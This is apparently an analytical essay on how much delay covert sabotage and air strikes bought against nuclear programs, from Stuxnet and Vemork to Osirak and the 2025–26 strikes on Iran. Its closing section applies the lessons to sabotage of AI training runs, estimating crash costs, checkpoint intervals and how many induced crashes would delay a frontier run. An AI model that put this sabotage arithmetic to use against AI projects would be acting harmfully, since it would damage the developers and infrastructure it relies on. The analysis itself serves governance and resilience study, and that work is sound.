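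The evidence that Stuxnet caused the breakages is circumstantial. The code returns motors to 1,064 hertz, which a government official who followed the program had given Albright's institute in 2008 as the IR-1's nominal frequency. The timing also fits. In November 2010 the head of Iran's atomic energy organization said that a virus had reached its nuclear sites "one year and several months ago". President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that malicious software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the brands of motor drive that the worm targeted, because Iran had never let inspectors see the control equipment closely enough to tell. A batch of badly made centrifuges could also explain the damage, but not why the machines ran for months before failing.

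"Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?" called Stuxnet "a reasonable explanation" for the damage and was labeled a preliminary assessment. Later writers dropped the caution. Aanonsen, for example, cites the report for an estimate that Stuxnet destroyed more than a thousand centrifuges. Langner, who knew the code better than most, wrote that nobody had published how many controllers the worm infected, and that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had a completely different cause.

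### Why a growing stock can hide a delay

Iran's output of low-enriched uranium rose from 80 to 120 kilograms a month during the 2009 to 2010 attack window, according to the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank skeptical of cyberattacks on Iran. Cato also reports that the stock grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Both totals appear to be cumulative production, not the amount in storage, since by 2013 Iran had enriched some of the material further. Cumulative production is the better measure here because it does not fall when Iran uses some of the uranium.

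Inspectors' counts show that the number of operating centrifuges fell for most of the attack, from 28 enriching cascades in August 2009 to 23 a year later, although Cato also says the number rose. The IAEA did not report an increase, of about 1,000 centrifuges, until November 2010.

So fewer machines were making more enriched uranium. If the 80-kilogram figure is for August 2009 and the 120-kilogram figure is for August 2010, monthly output per cascade rose by about 80 percent, from 2.9 kilograms to 5.2. Either the remaining cascades were running much better, or Iran had been underusing them. Part of the increase may have come from feeding more gas through them. Albright and colleagues found that after February 2010 the plant used proportionally more uranium gas for the same output, which might mean that the centrifuges were separating it less efficiently. Output also stayed far below what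 the IR-1's designers intended.

The sabotage could still have caused a delay, because a stock can grow quickly and still grow more slowly than it would have otherwise. If the six cascades that A26 lost had kept enriching, each producing the same 5.2 kilograms a month as the others, the plant would have made about 151 kilograms a month instead of 120. Over a year the difference is about 375 kilograms, or three months' output. A shortfall of that size is almost invisible on a graph that climbs nearly tenfold in five years. The sabotage would have delayed Iran in reaching its 2013 total by about three months at most, because later production was faster and made up the shortfall sooner.

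But the calculation depends on what Iran would have done without Stuxnet, which is uncertain. Iran might have fed uranium into all 8,692 installed centrifuges, in which case the worm might have held back far more than six cascades. Or Iran may have been in no hurry. Langner thinks it preferred a long-term strategy to building a bomb quickly. The inspectors' reports cannot settle this because they cover only what Iran did with its machines, and Iran has never published its plans.

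### The competing estimates

The longest estimates came first. In January 2011 Meir Dagan, the retiring head of Israel's Mossad intelligence service, and Hillary Clinton, then the American secretary of state, each said that Iran's nuclear efforts had been set back by several years, as Broad and colleagues reported. The Russian security company Kaspersky Lab suggested that the worm might have set Iran back "five years or more", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*. The officials may have relied on secret intelligence that outsiders could not check. Their estimates also covered the whole program, so they included any effect of sanctions, faulty parts and Iran's own mistakes. Both officials served governments that most accounts hold responsible for the worm.

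Langner estimated that Stuxnet delayed Iran's program by two years. He accepted that it had not greatly reduced Iran's output, but he thought that had never been the aim. In his view, shortening the life of the centrifuges and baffling the engineers could delay Iran about as much as destroying every centrifuge at once, because Iran could already mass-produce the IR-1. In the summer of 2010 it was operating about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in reserve. He added that Pakistan lost 4,000 centrifuges to an earthquake in 1981 and still built a bomb.

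The reserve may have been smaller than that. By the IAEA's counts, about 5,100 centrifuges were installed but not enriching in August 2010, and nearly 2,000 of those were in the troubled A26. If these are Langner's spares, the sound reserve was closer to 3,000, still three times the number that broke. More importantly, Langner doesn't show how he arrived at two years. He notes that Pakistan went from nothing to low-enriched uranium in two years while Iran needed more than ten, but he also says Iran's trouble with its rotors may go back to 1987, two decades before the worm.

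Analysis of the code is good evidence of what the attackers wanted, but not of what they achieved, because it can't show how many machines the worm reached or how the operators responded.

Albright and colleagues worked instead from the inspectors' counts. In December 2010 they wrote that Stuxnet had failed if the goal was to destroy every centrifuge at Natanz, but might have succeeded for a while if the goal was to break a limited number without being noticed. A draft report from the same institute two months later, quoted in Daily Alert, concluded that the worm had delayed the centrifuge program in 2010 and slowed its expansion, but "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup of low-enriched uranium". Iran had less enrichment capacity than it would have had without the worm, but its stock of low-enriched uranium kept growing.

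The inspectors' counts are the most reliable numbers in the dispute, but they were taken about three months apart. If the plant's staff replaced broken centrifuges quickly, as they had reason to do in cascades that were enriching, the losses would not appear in the counts. Albright and colleagues also assumed, based on the official's remarks in 2008, that the IR-1 had been unreliable before the worm arrived. But Langner's sample dates from 2007, so the worm may already have been active when the official made those remarks.

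Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, took a similar view of the size of the effect. The Cato Institute quotes his judgment that the worm "at best" produced "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". He argues more broadly that turning malware into a weapon is so complex that attack is harder, and defense easier, than people generally think. In a later talk, summarized in the Hertie School's *Stuxnet revisited*, he said that Stuxnet had more influence on ideas about cyber warfare than cyber warfare ever had on Iranian enrichment. He also described the worm as one part of a set of campaigns spanning two decades, which makes it harder to say how much of any delay the worm alone caused.

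The most skeptical estimate, and the least familiar, comes from Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), she argues that the evidence of damage is circumstantial and inconclusive, and that Stuxnet may have left Iran better off. She relied on the IAEA's inventory of the Natanz plant, which she considered the most credible information available. According to that inventory, the plant performed better each year, including the year of the supposed damage. Infosecurity Magazine quotes her as allowing that growth might have been faster without Stuxnet, "but it is evident that there was no setback during that period".

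She argues that Stuxnet was a net benefit to Iran, partly because Iran learned from it to protect its nuclear sites better, which would make the next cyberattack harder. In her view, the world also came to believe that the program had suffered a major setback, so Iran could carry on quietly.

Rising output refutes the claim that Stuxnet pushed the program backward, which few analysts now defend, but output could have risen even if Stuxnet slowed the program, as Barzashka's own concession implies. She is right about output, but the number of cascades enriching fell for a year, which is at least some sign of a setback. The two benefits to Iran are also weaker than they look. Better security makes later sabotage less effective but adds nothing directly to Iran's stock of enriched uranium. And Iran did not get to progress quietly for long, because the UN Security Council tightened its sanctions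 in June 2010 and the European Union banned imports of Iranian oil in 2012. A government that overestimated the setback might still have felt less urgency in those years, but nobody has shown that any did.

### The net delay

Putting numbers into the net-delay formula, T × d × b × (1 − r) + O − L, makes the disagreement easier to see. If the goal is a given amount of low-enriched uranium, T is the number of months the worm kept cascades from enriching, d is 1 because those cascades produced nothing, and b is the share of the plant's output they would have supplied.

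The counts give a range for T of six to 17 months. The crates left the plant over six months, and 17 months passed between June 2009, when A26 was at its best, and November 2010, when the IAEA reported 1,000 more centrifuges enriching. Losing six of about 30 cascades gives b = 0.2. The longest case assumes the worm also stopped Iran from using the rest of its installed machines, so that 24 cascades were enriching instead of 53, which gives b = 0.55. The values of r, O and L are guesses because no published evidence measures them.

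| | Short case | Middle case | Long case |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, months affected | 6 | 12 | 17 |
| b, share of output affected | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| r, share made up elsewhere | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Direct delay, months | 0.1 | 1.2 | 9.4 |
| O, overhead, months | 0 | 1.2 | 6 |
| L, time gained by learning, months | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Net delay, months | −1.1 | 2.4 | 15.4 |

An overhead of 1.2 months corresponds to a 5 percent slowdown over two years, and an overhead of six months to a 25 percent slowdown. The short case matches Barzashka's view that Iran came out slightly ahead, and the middle case is close to Lindsay's temporary slowdown. The long case is a little over a year, less than the several years that officials claimed, and it requires every assumption to favor a longer delay. Iran was still installing cascades in A28 in the summer of 2009, so it could not have been running all 53 of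 them by June, even without the worm.

The direct delay can't be longer than T, which is at most 17 months if the damage began in mid-2009. If the total delay was several years, as some claim, the rest must have come from O, and Iran must have lost more time to its own reaction than to the broken machines. Confusing Iranian engineers was one of the attackers' aims, according to Langner, but nobody has measured how much delay the confusion caused. It may have caused little while the worm was running, since Aanonsen reports that managers at Natanz blamed human error.

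T could be longer if the first version was already harming the plant in 2007. For three years of interference to cause Langner's two-year delay, the worm would have had to cut the whole plant's output by two-thirds on average. Langner estimates that the IR-1 performed at best half as well as it could have. If the worm caused that entire shortfall for three years, the delay would be 18 months. But he thinks a likely reason for the poor performance is that the Iranians themselves lowered the gas pressure to protect their fragile rotors.

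The goal in these calculations is an amount of low-enriched uranium, but the attackers presumably cared about a bomb. If the goal is a bomb, b was close to zero in 2009 and 2010, because Iran was not making weapons-grade uranium and no later step was waiting for the lost output. Barzashka therefore thought the timing was a mistake. Firstpost quotes her as writing that a cyberattack could have given other countries "valuable time" if Iran had already begun producing weapons-grade material. In a rush for a bomb, Iran would also have had fewer idle cascades to fall back on, so r would have been lower. But a worm that takes years to prepare is hard to hold back until the week when it would matter most, because the operators may change their equipment or find the worm first.

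## How much delay other covert campaigns and air strikes bought

Stuxnet is the best-measured act of covert sabotage, yet estimates of its effect range from a small gain for Iran to several years of delay. There is less quantitative data on other campaigns against nuclear and missile programs, but some ended long enough ago that historians know how the programs turned out. In both Iraq and Iran, the same program came under covert and open attack.

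### Heavy water in Norway and rocket engineers in Egypt

During the Second World War the Allies attacked Norsk Hydro's plant at Vemork, in southern Norway, four times. It was Germany's only large source of heavy water. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and both heavy water and very pure graphite do this well. The Americans used graphite, but German physicists had set it aside after testing samples that were not pure enough, so they depended on Vemork.

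In November 1942 two gliders carrying British soldiers crashed on the way to the plant, and all the soldiers died in the crashes or were killed by the Germans. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos trained in Britain got into the basement and blew up the cells that concentrated the heavy water, destroying about 500 kilograms of it as well. The plant was producing again within a few months. In November 1943 American bombers dropped hundreds of bombs, most of which missed. The bombs killed about 20 Norwegian civilians and did little damage to the heavy-water cells, but the Germans then decided to stop production and ship their stock to Germany. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it across a lake, killing 18 people.

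Only the ferry sinking was close to covert, meaning deniable. The commandos of 1943 wore British uniforms and left a submachine gun behind so that the Germans would blame soldiers rather than local people.

Kurt Diebner, who led part of the German work, said after the war that losing the Norwegian heavy water was the main reason Germany never achieved a self-sustaining reactor. The last German reactor experiment, in the spring of 1945, used about 1.5 tonnes of heavy water and probably needed to be about 50 percent larger to sustain a chain reaction. The 500 kilograms lost in 1943 would have supplied two-thirds of the extra heavy water, though the experimenters were also short of uranium. The attacks may well have denied Germany a reactor. They almost certainly did not delay a German bomb, because the army had concluded in 1942 that no bomb would be ready in time to affect the war, and Germany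 never built the large plants needed to make one.

Egypt's rocket program depended on German engineers, who had largely designed the rockets it test-fired in July 1962. Israel's Mossad then began trying to frighten them away. Heinz Krug, whose Munich company bought parts for the project, vanished that September. A letter bomb maimed a leading engineer's secretary, and a parcel bomb killed five Egyptians at a rocket factory. In March 1963 Swiss police arrested two agents for threatening an engineer's daughter, and the head of Mossad resigned soon afterward. Most of the Germans left over the next few years, and Egypt never put the rockets into service.

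It is hard to say how much of this was due to the threats. The engineers had not solved guidance, and Egypt was short of money. After the arrests, Israel relied more on diplomacy, and West Germany helped many of the engineers find good jobs at home. Those offers may have done more than the bombs, but they could work only because the key staff were foreigners on contracts who could leave.

### Covert pressure on Iraq and Iran

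In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor and a smaller companion, together known as Osirak or Osiraq. In April 1979 explosions at a plant in the south of France damaged the two reactor cores before they could leave for Iraq. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) attributes the explosions to Israeli agents. Its author, Dan Reiter, is a political scientist at Emory University and the best-known critic of the later air raid on the same reactor. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of *Raid on the Sun*, a history of the Israeli campaign, adds that an unknown group telephoned the French police to claim responsibility and never surfaced again.

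France delivered the reactor anyway. By June 1981 it stood near Baghdad, not yet running, so the explosions delayed it by less than 26 months, and probably by much less. Somebody also killed three men who worked for the program. Reiter identifies them as an Egyptian engineer and two Iraqis, and says only that Israeli agents may have been responsible. The *Raid on the Sun* review says all three were Iraqis and that Israel killed them. Reiter also mentions a false laser patent that Israel filed to mislead Arab researchers, but does not say whether it misled anyone.

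Tampered supplies are the hardest method to assess. Around 2000 the CIA used a Russian scientist to pass Iran flawed drawings of a bomb component. Critics think this may have helped Iran, since a competent engineer could find the flaw and learn from the rest, but the US government has disputed this. The CIA also recruited members of a Swiss family who supplied centrifuge parts to Iran and Libya, and inspectors later found vacuum pumps that somebody had altered to fail. In 2006 about 50 centrifuges at Natanz blew up, which the head of Iran's atomic energy organization blamed on tampered power supplies. Iran was then running its first full cascade of 164 machines, so the loss was large. But Iran built more, and within three years it had thousands running.

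Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed four Iranian scientists. In November 2020, an ambush near Tehran killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western intelligence agencies regarded as the leader of Iran's past weapons work. Iran blamed Israel, and most analysts agree. The killings had no visible effect on enrichment, and Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium kept climbing steeply. Any delay would more likely have been in weapon design, but American agencies believe that Iran stopped its work on a warhead in 2003, in which case the killings could delay a weapon only if that work restarted.

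Israel killed many more scientists in June 2025, and experts disagree about what that achieved. David Albright, whose institute compiled the inspectors' counts at Natanz, accepts that bombs can't destroy knowledge but told Reuters that "know-how certainly can be destroyed". He thinks the killings made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. Ephraim Asculai, who worked at Israel's atomic energy commission for four decades, told Israel National News' *The threat from Isfahan* in November 2026 that Iran still has all the people and knowledge it needs. Both may be right if the survivors know the theory but have lost colleagues with practical experience.

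On July 2, 2020, an explosion wrecked the hall at Natanz where Iran assembled its advanced centrifuges. Iranian officials admitted that it would slow production, and unnamed foreign officials spoke of a delay of a year or two. Iran then announced that it would build a replacement inside a nearby mountain. According to Kikar HaShabbat's *חמישה חודשים של מלחמה* ("Five months of war"), an Israeli summary of New York Times reporting from August 2026, Iran buried the site deep enough to withstand bunker-busting bombs, and satellite images show that construction continued after the air strikes of June 2025. By August 2026, Donald Trump had repeatedly threatened to bomb the site but had not done so. The explosion delayed Iran somewhat but also gave it a reason to build a site much harder to attack.

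Another explosion at Natanz, on April 11, 2021, cut the power to the underground centrifuges. Intelligence officials told reporters that restoring production could take at least nine months. In late May inspectors found about 20 cascades enriching uranium, compared with 35 or more before the explosion. If the number then returned steadily to its earlier level over six months, Iran would have lost about two months of output.

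But within a week of the explosion Iran had begun enriching uranium to 60 percent, up from a maximum of 20 percent. This mattered more than the lost output, because most of the work of enrichment comes at the start. Uranium at 20 percent has already had about 90 percent of the work needed to reach the 90 percent level used in weapons, and uranium at 60 percent has had about 98 percent (assuming the plant leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste). Going from 20 to 60 percent therefore cut the remaining work by about three-quarters. Iranian officials presented the move as their answer to the explosion, though it also improved their bargaining position in the talks then under way in Vienna.

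### What the 1981 raid on Osirak delayed

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the larger Osirak reactor in less than two minutes, before it had started up. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear program by as many as 15 years. Reiter argues that it did not substantially delay the program.

He begins with the reactor, which was poorly designed for making plutonium, and uses several estimates of its possible yearly output to set a rough upper limit on the delay. The calculation assumes that the reactor would have run from the start of 1982 and that a bomb needs 5 kilograms of plutonium, which is enough only for a very sophisticated design. After the raid Iraq turned to enriching uranium, and Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who ran the program, estimated in 1990 that it would have enough for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. The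 last column of the table gives the time between the date the reactor would have produced 5 kilograms of plutonium and Jafar's date.

| Estimate by | Plutonium per year | First 5 kg | Delay in getting bomb material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 1982 | 11–12 years |
| France | 4 kg | 1983 | 10–11 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 1984 | 9–10 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 1987 | 6–7 years |
| US Congressional Research Service | One bomb's worth in 10–30 years | 1992–2012 | 2 years at most |

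Even the Israeli estimate is shorter than Barak's 15 years. Reiter thinks none of the long delays in the table are realistic, because Iraq could not have made plutonium at Osirak in secret. French technicians were always at the reactor, and IAEA inspectors would have visited every two to four weeks. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of radioactive uranium rods, each weighing up to 20 kilograms, in and out of the reactor pool. It would also have used much more fuel than research did, and France could have stopped supplying it. If he is right, Iraq could not have secretly made plutonium at Osirak even without the raid, so b in the net-delay formula was close to zero.

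Iraq also needed a working bomb design. Reiter lists several problems that its scientists had not fully solved by 1991, including the explosive lenses that compress the bomb's core. If the design could not have been ready before 1993, plutonium made in 1983 would have sat unused for ten years, and the raid would have delayed the bomb by a year at most. But Iraq might have worked faster on the design if it had already had the plutonium.

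Jeremy Tamsett, whose defense of the Osirak raid Reiter considers the best argued, points out that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. He thinks this is because the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which was too difficult for it. Reiter answers that Tamsett assumes the reactor could have produced 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times even the Israeli estimate, and that he underestimates Iraq's progress with enrichment. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more and plans for a secret plant of 1,000.

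Reiter also suspects that the raid sped up Iraq's nuclear program. Saddam Hussein had imprisoned Jafar in 1979, but in September 1981 he brought Jafar back to the program and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Reiter reports that the program then grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their plants. Iraq remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors could confirm that Osirak was a ruin while the weapons work went on elsewhere.

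*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, concludes that the raid on Osirak forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route but also triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. In an earlier article quoted by Media Matters, Braut-Hegghammer dates the secret program, which had its own staff and ample funds, to September 1981.

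Reiter writes that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb, whereas Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq had not begun to pursue one seriously before the raid. If Reiter is right, the raid enlarged an existing effort and moved it out of sight, but if Braut-Hegghammer is right, the raid started the effort. The growth in staff doesn't settle the question, because Iraq was at war with Iran until 1988 and had other reasons to want a bomb. Much of Reiter's new evidence comes from former Iraqi scientists and officials, some of whom accuse others of exaggerating. The Duelfer Report, the American study, conducted after the 2003 invasion, of Iraq's weapons programs, concluded that the raid and Iraq's failure to rebuild the reactor pushed Iraq into secret enrichment, but only "by the mid-1980s" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005).

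Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and lost the war that followed, and sanctions and inspections then shut down its nuclear program. Kenneth Pollack, a former National Security Council official whom Reiter quotes, argues that Israel's 1981 raid delayed Iraq just long enough for this to happen. Reiter disagrees because he thinks Iraq would not have had a bomb by 1991 even without the raid. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* adds that the enlarged program might have produced a bomb if not for the 1991 bombing. A short delay can be decisive if another event then stops the program, but Israel could not have known in 1981 that Saddam would invade Kuwait.

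France delivered the reactor after the 1979 explosions but refused to rebuild it after the 1981 raid, although Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay. The raid did far more damage, but France also had a new president, François Mitterrand, who had taken office in May 1981 and wanted tighter controls on nuclear exports.

### The air strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel began a 12-day air campaign against Iran on June 13, 2025, and on June 22 American aircraft and missiles hit the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, expected "very significant damage" to the centrifuges at Fordow, UN News (2025) reported. Trump said the sites were "totally destroyed" and that Iran would never rebuild them, according to Fortune (2025). An early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, put the setback at "a few months", according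 to MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025). In July the Pentagon's spokesman estimated it at one to two years.

The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say*, a Reuters story from May 2026, reports that American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months before the June 2025 strikes, and in nine months to a year after them. The difference is three to nine months, depending on which ends of the two ranges one compares. The estimate had not changed two months into a new war that the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026, partly because American strikes in that war concentrated on conventional forces.

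Destroying three enrichment plants added so little delay because Iran had already done most of the enriching. It held about 440 kilograms of uranium at 60 percent, which the IAEA considers enough for ten bombs if enriched further. A small plant could do the remaining enrichment. On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported on November 13 that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

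Grossi told the UN Security Council in late October 2026 that the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged sites since June 2025, according to Associated Press' *Iran hasn’t tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026). That is a gross delay of at least 16 months at the known plants, but it doesn't show how long repairs would take, because Iran may be waiting for the threat of more strikes to pass or working somewhere else. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, and that the IAEA cannot conclude that Iran has diverted no nuclear material.

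Recent judgments still differ. According to Kikar HaShabbat, James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimated in August 2026 that Iran could make a bomb in under a year, and perhaps much less, if left alone. Asculai says the strikes and earlier operations have substantially delayed Iran, but he doubts that the military damage will delay it by more than another two or three years.

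Much of this disagreement is about which goal is being delayed. Rebuilding an enrichment industry would take years, while making one bomb from the existing stock might take months. The intelligence estimate also counts time only from when Iran decides to build a bomb. If Iran never decides to, the bombing has delayed nothing, and if the bombing causes that decision, Iran could get a bomb sooner than it otherwise would have.

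There is a similar dispute about how much the air campaign reduced Iran's ability to make missiles. According to Okaz's *هل لا تزال إيران قادرة على تصنيع الصواريخ؟* ("Is Iran still able to make missiles?"), a Saudi summary of Bloomberg's reporting from October 2026, Western officials believe that Iran can still make missiles and quickly add to its stock. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, thinks the campaign has probably weakened much of Iran's prewar production capacity for a long time. Becca Wasser of Bloomberg Economics says Iran recovered some capacity once the large American attacks stopped.

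### The cases side by side

| Case | Covert or open | Estimated delay | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian heavy water, 1943–44 | Open, except the ferry sinking | A few months after the raid; may have prevented a reactor; about zero for a bomb | Strong on damage, fair on effect |
| Egypt's German engineers, 1962–65 | Covert, exposed in 1963 | Program failed; share due to threats unknown | Weak |
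| Reactor parts in France, 1979 | Covert | Under 26 months, probably much less | Fair on the upper limit |
| Tampered supplies to Iran, 2000s | Covert | Unknown | Very weak |
| Killings of Iranian scientists, 2010–20 | Covert | None visible in enrichment; unknown for weapon design | Weak |
| Natanz assembly hall, 2020 | Covert | One to two years for advanced centrifuges, by officials' estimates | Weak |
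| Natanz power failure, 2021 | Covert | About two months of output | Fair |
| Osirak, 1981 | Open | From a gain for Iraq to 15 years | Plentiful but disputed |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Open | Three to nine months for a bomb; possibly years for the enrichment industry | Fair, but weaker since inspectors lost access |

### What made delays longer or shorter

The longest delays came when a program needed something it could not replace by itself. Germany needed Norwegian heavy water, but only because its physicists had given up on graphite. Egypt needed foreign engineers, and Iraq needed a French reactor. In each case, the damage led to lasting delay because of other people's decisions, which a saboteur can make more likely but can't count on. The Germans repaired Vemork after the raid, then abandoned it after a bombing that had mostly missed. West Germany helped draw the engineers home, and France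 declined to rebuild Osirak.

Having few experts makes a program vulnerable only if nobody is training more, and Iran had its own universities to train them. Fereydoon Abbasi, a physicist who survived an attempt on his life in November 2010, became head of Iran's atomic energy organization a few months later.

Alternative routes shorten a delay. If a project is following several routes at once, the loss of the fastest one delays it only until the next one is finished:

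delay = finishing date of the next-fastest route − finishing date of the lost route

That is why estimates of the delay from the Osirak strike depend so heavily on when enrichment would have caught up. A stock of partly finished material works like a nearly complete route to a bomb, and Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent is the clearest example. In AI, the close counterparts are saved checkpoints and rival laboratories a few weeks behind the leader.

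Attacks tend to encourage the target to disperse its facilities, which reduces the damage from later attacks. Reiter writes that Iraq, Iran and North Korea all learned from Israel's raid on Osirak to spread out and hide their nuclear plants. An essay on the History News Network describes the raid as a one-time benefit to Israel for the same reason. Dispersal also takes time and money, which adds to the net delay at first.

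Attacks can also strengthen a government's resolve. Saddam expanded his nuclear program after an attack, and Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent after another, although both governments also had other motives. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that limited strikes may halt a program for a while but can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Covert action can create the same false sense of security, since a saboteur who overestimates the damage may stop watching closely.

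All these programs were slow by AI standards. Iraq spent a decade on its secret effort, so a delay of a few months made little difference. An AI company with a lead of about seven months would lose most of that lead if its whole project stopped for as long as Vemork or Natanz took to recover, though spare capacity makes such a complete stop unlikely.

### The missing cases

This record includes only operations that somebody noticed and described. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys the cases in which states bombed nuclear facilities or considered it, and finds such attacks relatively rare. That survey was possible because bombing is hard to hide, but nobody can make a comparable list of covert sabotage.

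The record of known operations omits sabotage that the target mistook for bad luck, which makes covert methods look weaker than they are. Researchers took about 21 years to identify fast16, malware that altered engineering calculations. The record also omits failures, which makes covert methods look stronger, because no agency announces that a faulty part never reached the right machine. Suppose that known operations make up a third of all operations and caused an average delay of three months. The true average is one month if all the others failed, and seven months if each of the others caused nine months of delay.

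Norway is the best check on this bias because historians have the wartime records, including those of the failed glider operation. Two of the four attacks destroyed their targets. Leaving out the failures would double the saboteurs' apparent success rate, from 50% to 100%.

Undetected sabotage should still lengthen a program, and it could explain some of the gap between Iran's slow progress in enrichment and Pakistan's much faster progress. But Iraq's secret program was also grossly inefficient, with no known sabotage, so a slow program is weak evidence of an attack.

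The people who know most also have reasons to mislead. Sponsors want their operations to look worthwhile, as Trump did when he declared the Iranian sites destroyed. A target may understate the damage to look strong or exaggerate it to be left alone. Reiter writes that Iraq used the ruins of Osirak to pretend that its nuclear projects were over just as it was starting the larger one.

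## How training runs absorb faults and tampering

Stuxnet's makers could hide their sabotage because the centrifuges it targeted already broke often. Large training runs also break often, and the companies that operate them publish how much time they lose. A chip that fails by itself stops a run in much the same way as a sabotaged one, so these records give a fair idea of how much time crude sabotage could waste. They are weaker evidence about subtle tampering, because a saboteur can choose where and when to do damage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, describes a world in which countries slow each other's AI projects through sabotage, and lists the effectiveness of the various methods among its open questions.

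### What a crash costs

The chips in a pretraining run work in step, so if one stops, the rest wait. Software detects the failure, replaces the broken machine with a spare and restarts the whole job from the latest checkpoint, usually without human help. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a small run of this kind, which used 60 machines with 480 GPUs, had four spare machines and ran into hardware trouble almost every week. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google went further by keeping spare machines running and holding extra copies of the model in the memory of its own AI chips, called TPUs, so that a run could recover from an intact copy.

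Operators also have to find the machine that caused the trouble. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at Meta that collects data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds to identify which machines the others are waiting for. In a test with about 1,500 deliberately caused failures, it identified the right server in 97.8 percent of cases and narrowed the search to a few candidates in the rest.

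The expected loss from one crash is simple to estimate:

lost time ≈ C ÷ 2 + R

Meta's system saves a permanent checkpoint every 100 steps, and a step takes about 20 seconds, so checkpoints are about 33 minutes apart. A crash is equally likely at any moment between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys half an interval of work, or about 17 minutes. Restarting a job on 100,000 GPUs takes up to 10 minutes. Each crash therefore delays the run by about 27 minutes, and a saboteur would have to cause about 380 crashes to delay it by a week.

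Operators can also respond to more frequent crashes by saving more often. If saving takes S minutes and a crash comes every F minutes, the share of time lost is roughly

S ÷ C + C ÷ (2F) + R ÷ F

Saving and repeated work together take the least time when the interval between saves is C = √(2SF), where S is the time a save takes and F is the average time between crashes. Suppose that saving takes 6 seconds, restarting takes 3 minutes and a crash comes every 160 minutes (all assumed figures). The best interval is then 5.7 minutes, saving and repeated work take 3.5 percent of the time, and restarts take 1.9 percent. If a saboteur makes crashes four times as frequent and the operator shortens the interval to 2.8 minutes, the share spent on saving and repeated work only doubles, to 7.1 percent, while the share spent on restarts quadruples, to 7.5 percent. Speeding up restarts is therefore worthwhile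 at high failure rates.

Teams quickly learn to lose less progress when training stops. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) compares early pretraining jobs, which developers restarted by hand and which lost a lot of progress, with a job a month later that lost much less. By then the team was saving more often and had added a way to keep the latest results when it stopped a job.

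### The interruption record

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) contains the best-known log of training interruptions. Over 54 days of pretraining on 16,384 GPUs, the job stopped 466 times, 419 of them unexpectedly. Confirmed or suspected hardware trouble caused about 78 percent of the unexpected stops. The run still spent more than 90 percent of the time training, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. At 8.6 interruptions a day, it therefore lost an average of at most about 17 minutes to each one.

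Older runs were smaller and stopped less often. The 2024 survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* collects figures for two of them, BLOOM and OPT.

| Run | Chips | Interruptions | Time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 GPUs | 1–2 GPU failures a week | Not given |
| OPT | 992 GPUs | One every 8 hours or so | Not given |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 GPUs | One every 3 hours | Over 90% |
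| Later Meta run | About 32,000 GPUs | One every 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Several groups of 8,960 TPUs | Several an hour | 93% |
| Meta, largest scale | About 100,000 GPUs | One every 18 minutes | 44%, or 80% with a new method (both calculated) |

The 2.6 hours between interruptions in the later Meta run follows from the rate Salpekar and colleagues report, 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, if each server holds eight GPUs. At that rate, a loss of 3 to 5 percent is five to eight minutes per interruption, less than half the upper limit for Llama 3, even though the later run used twice as many chips.

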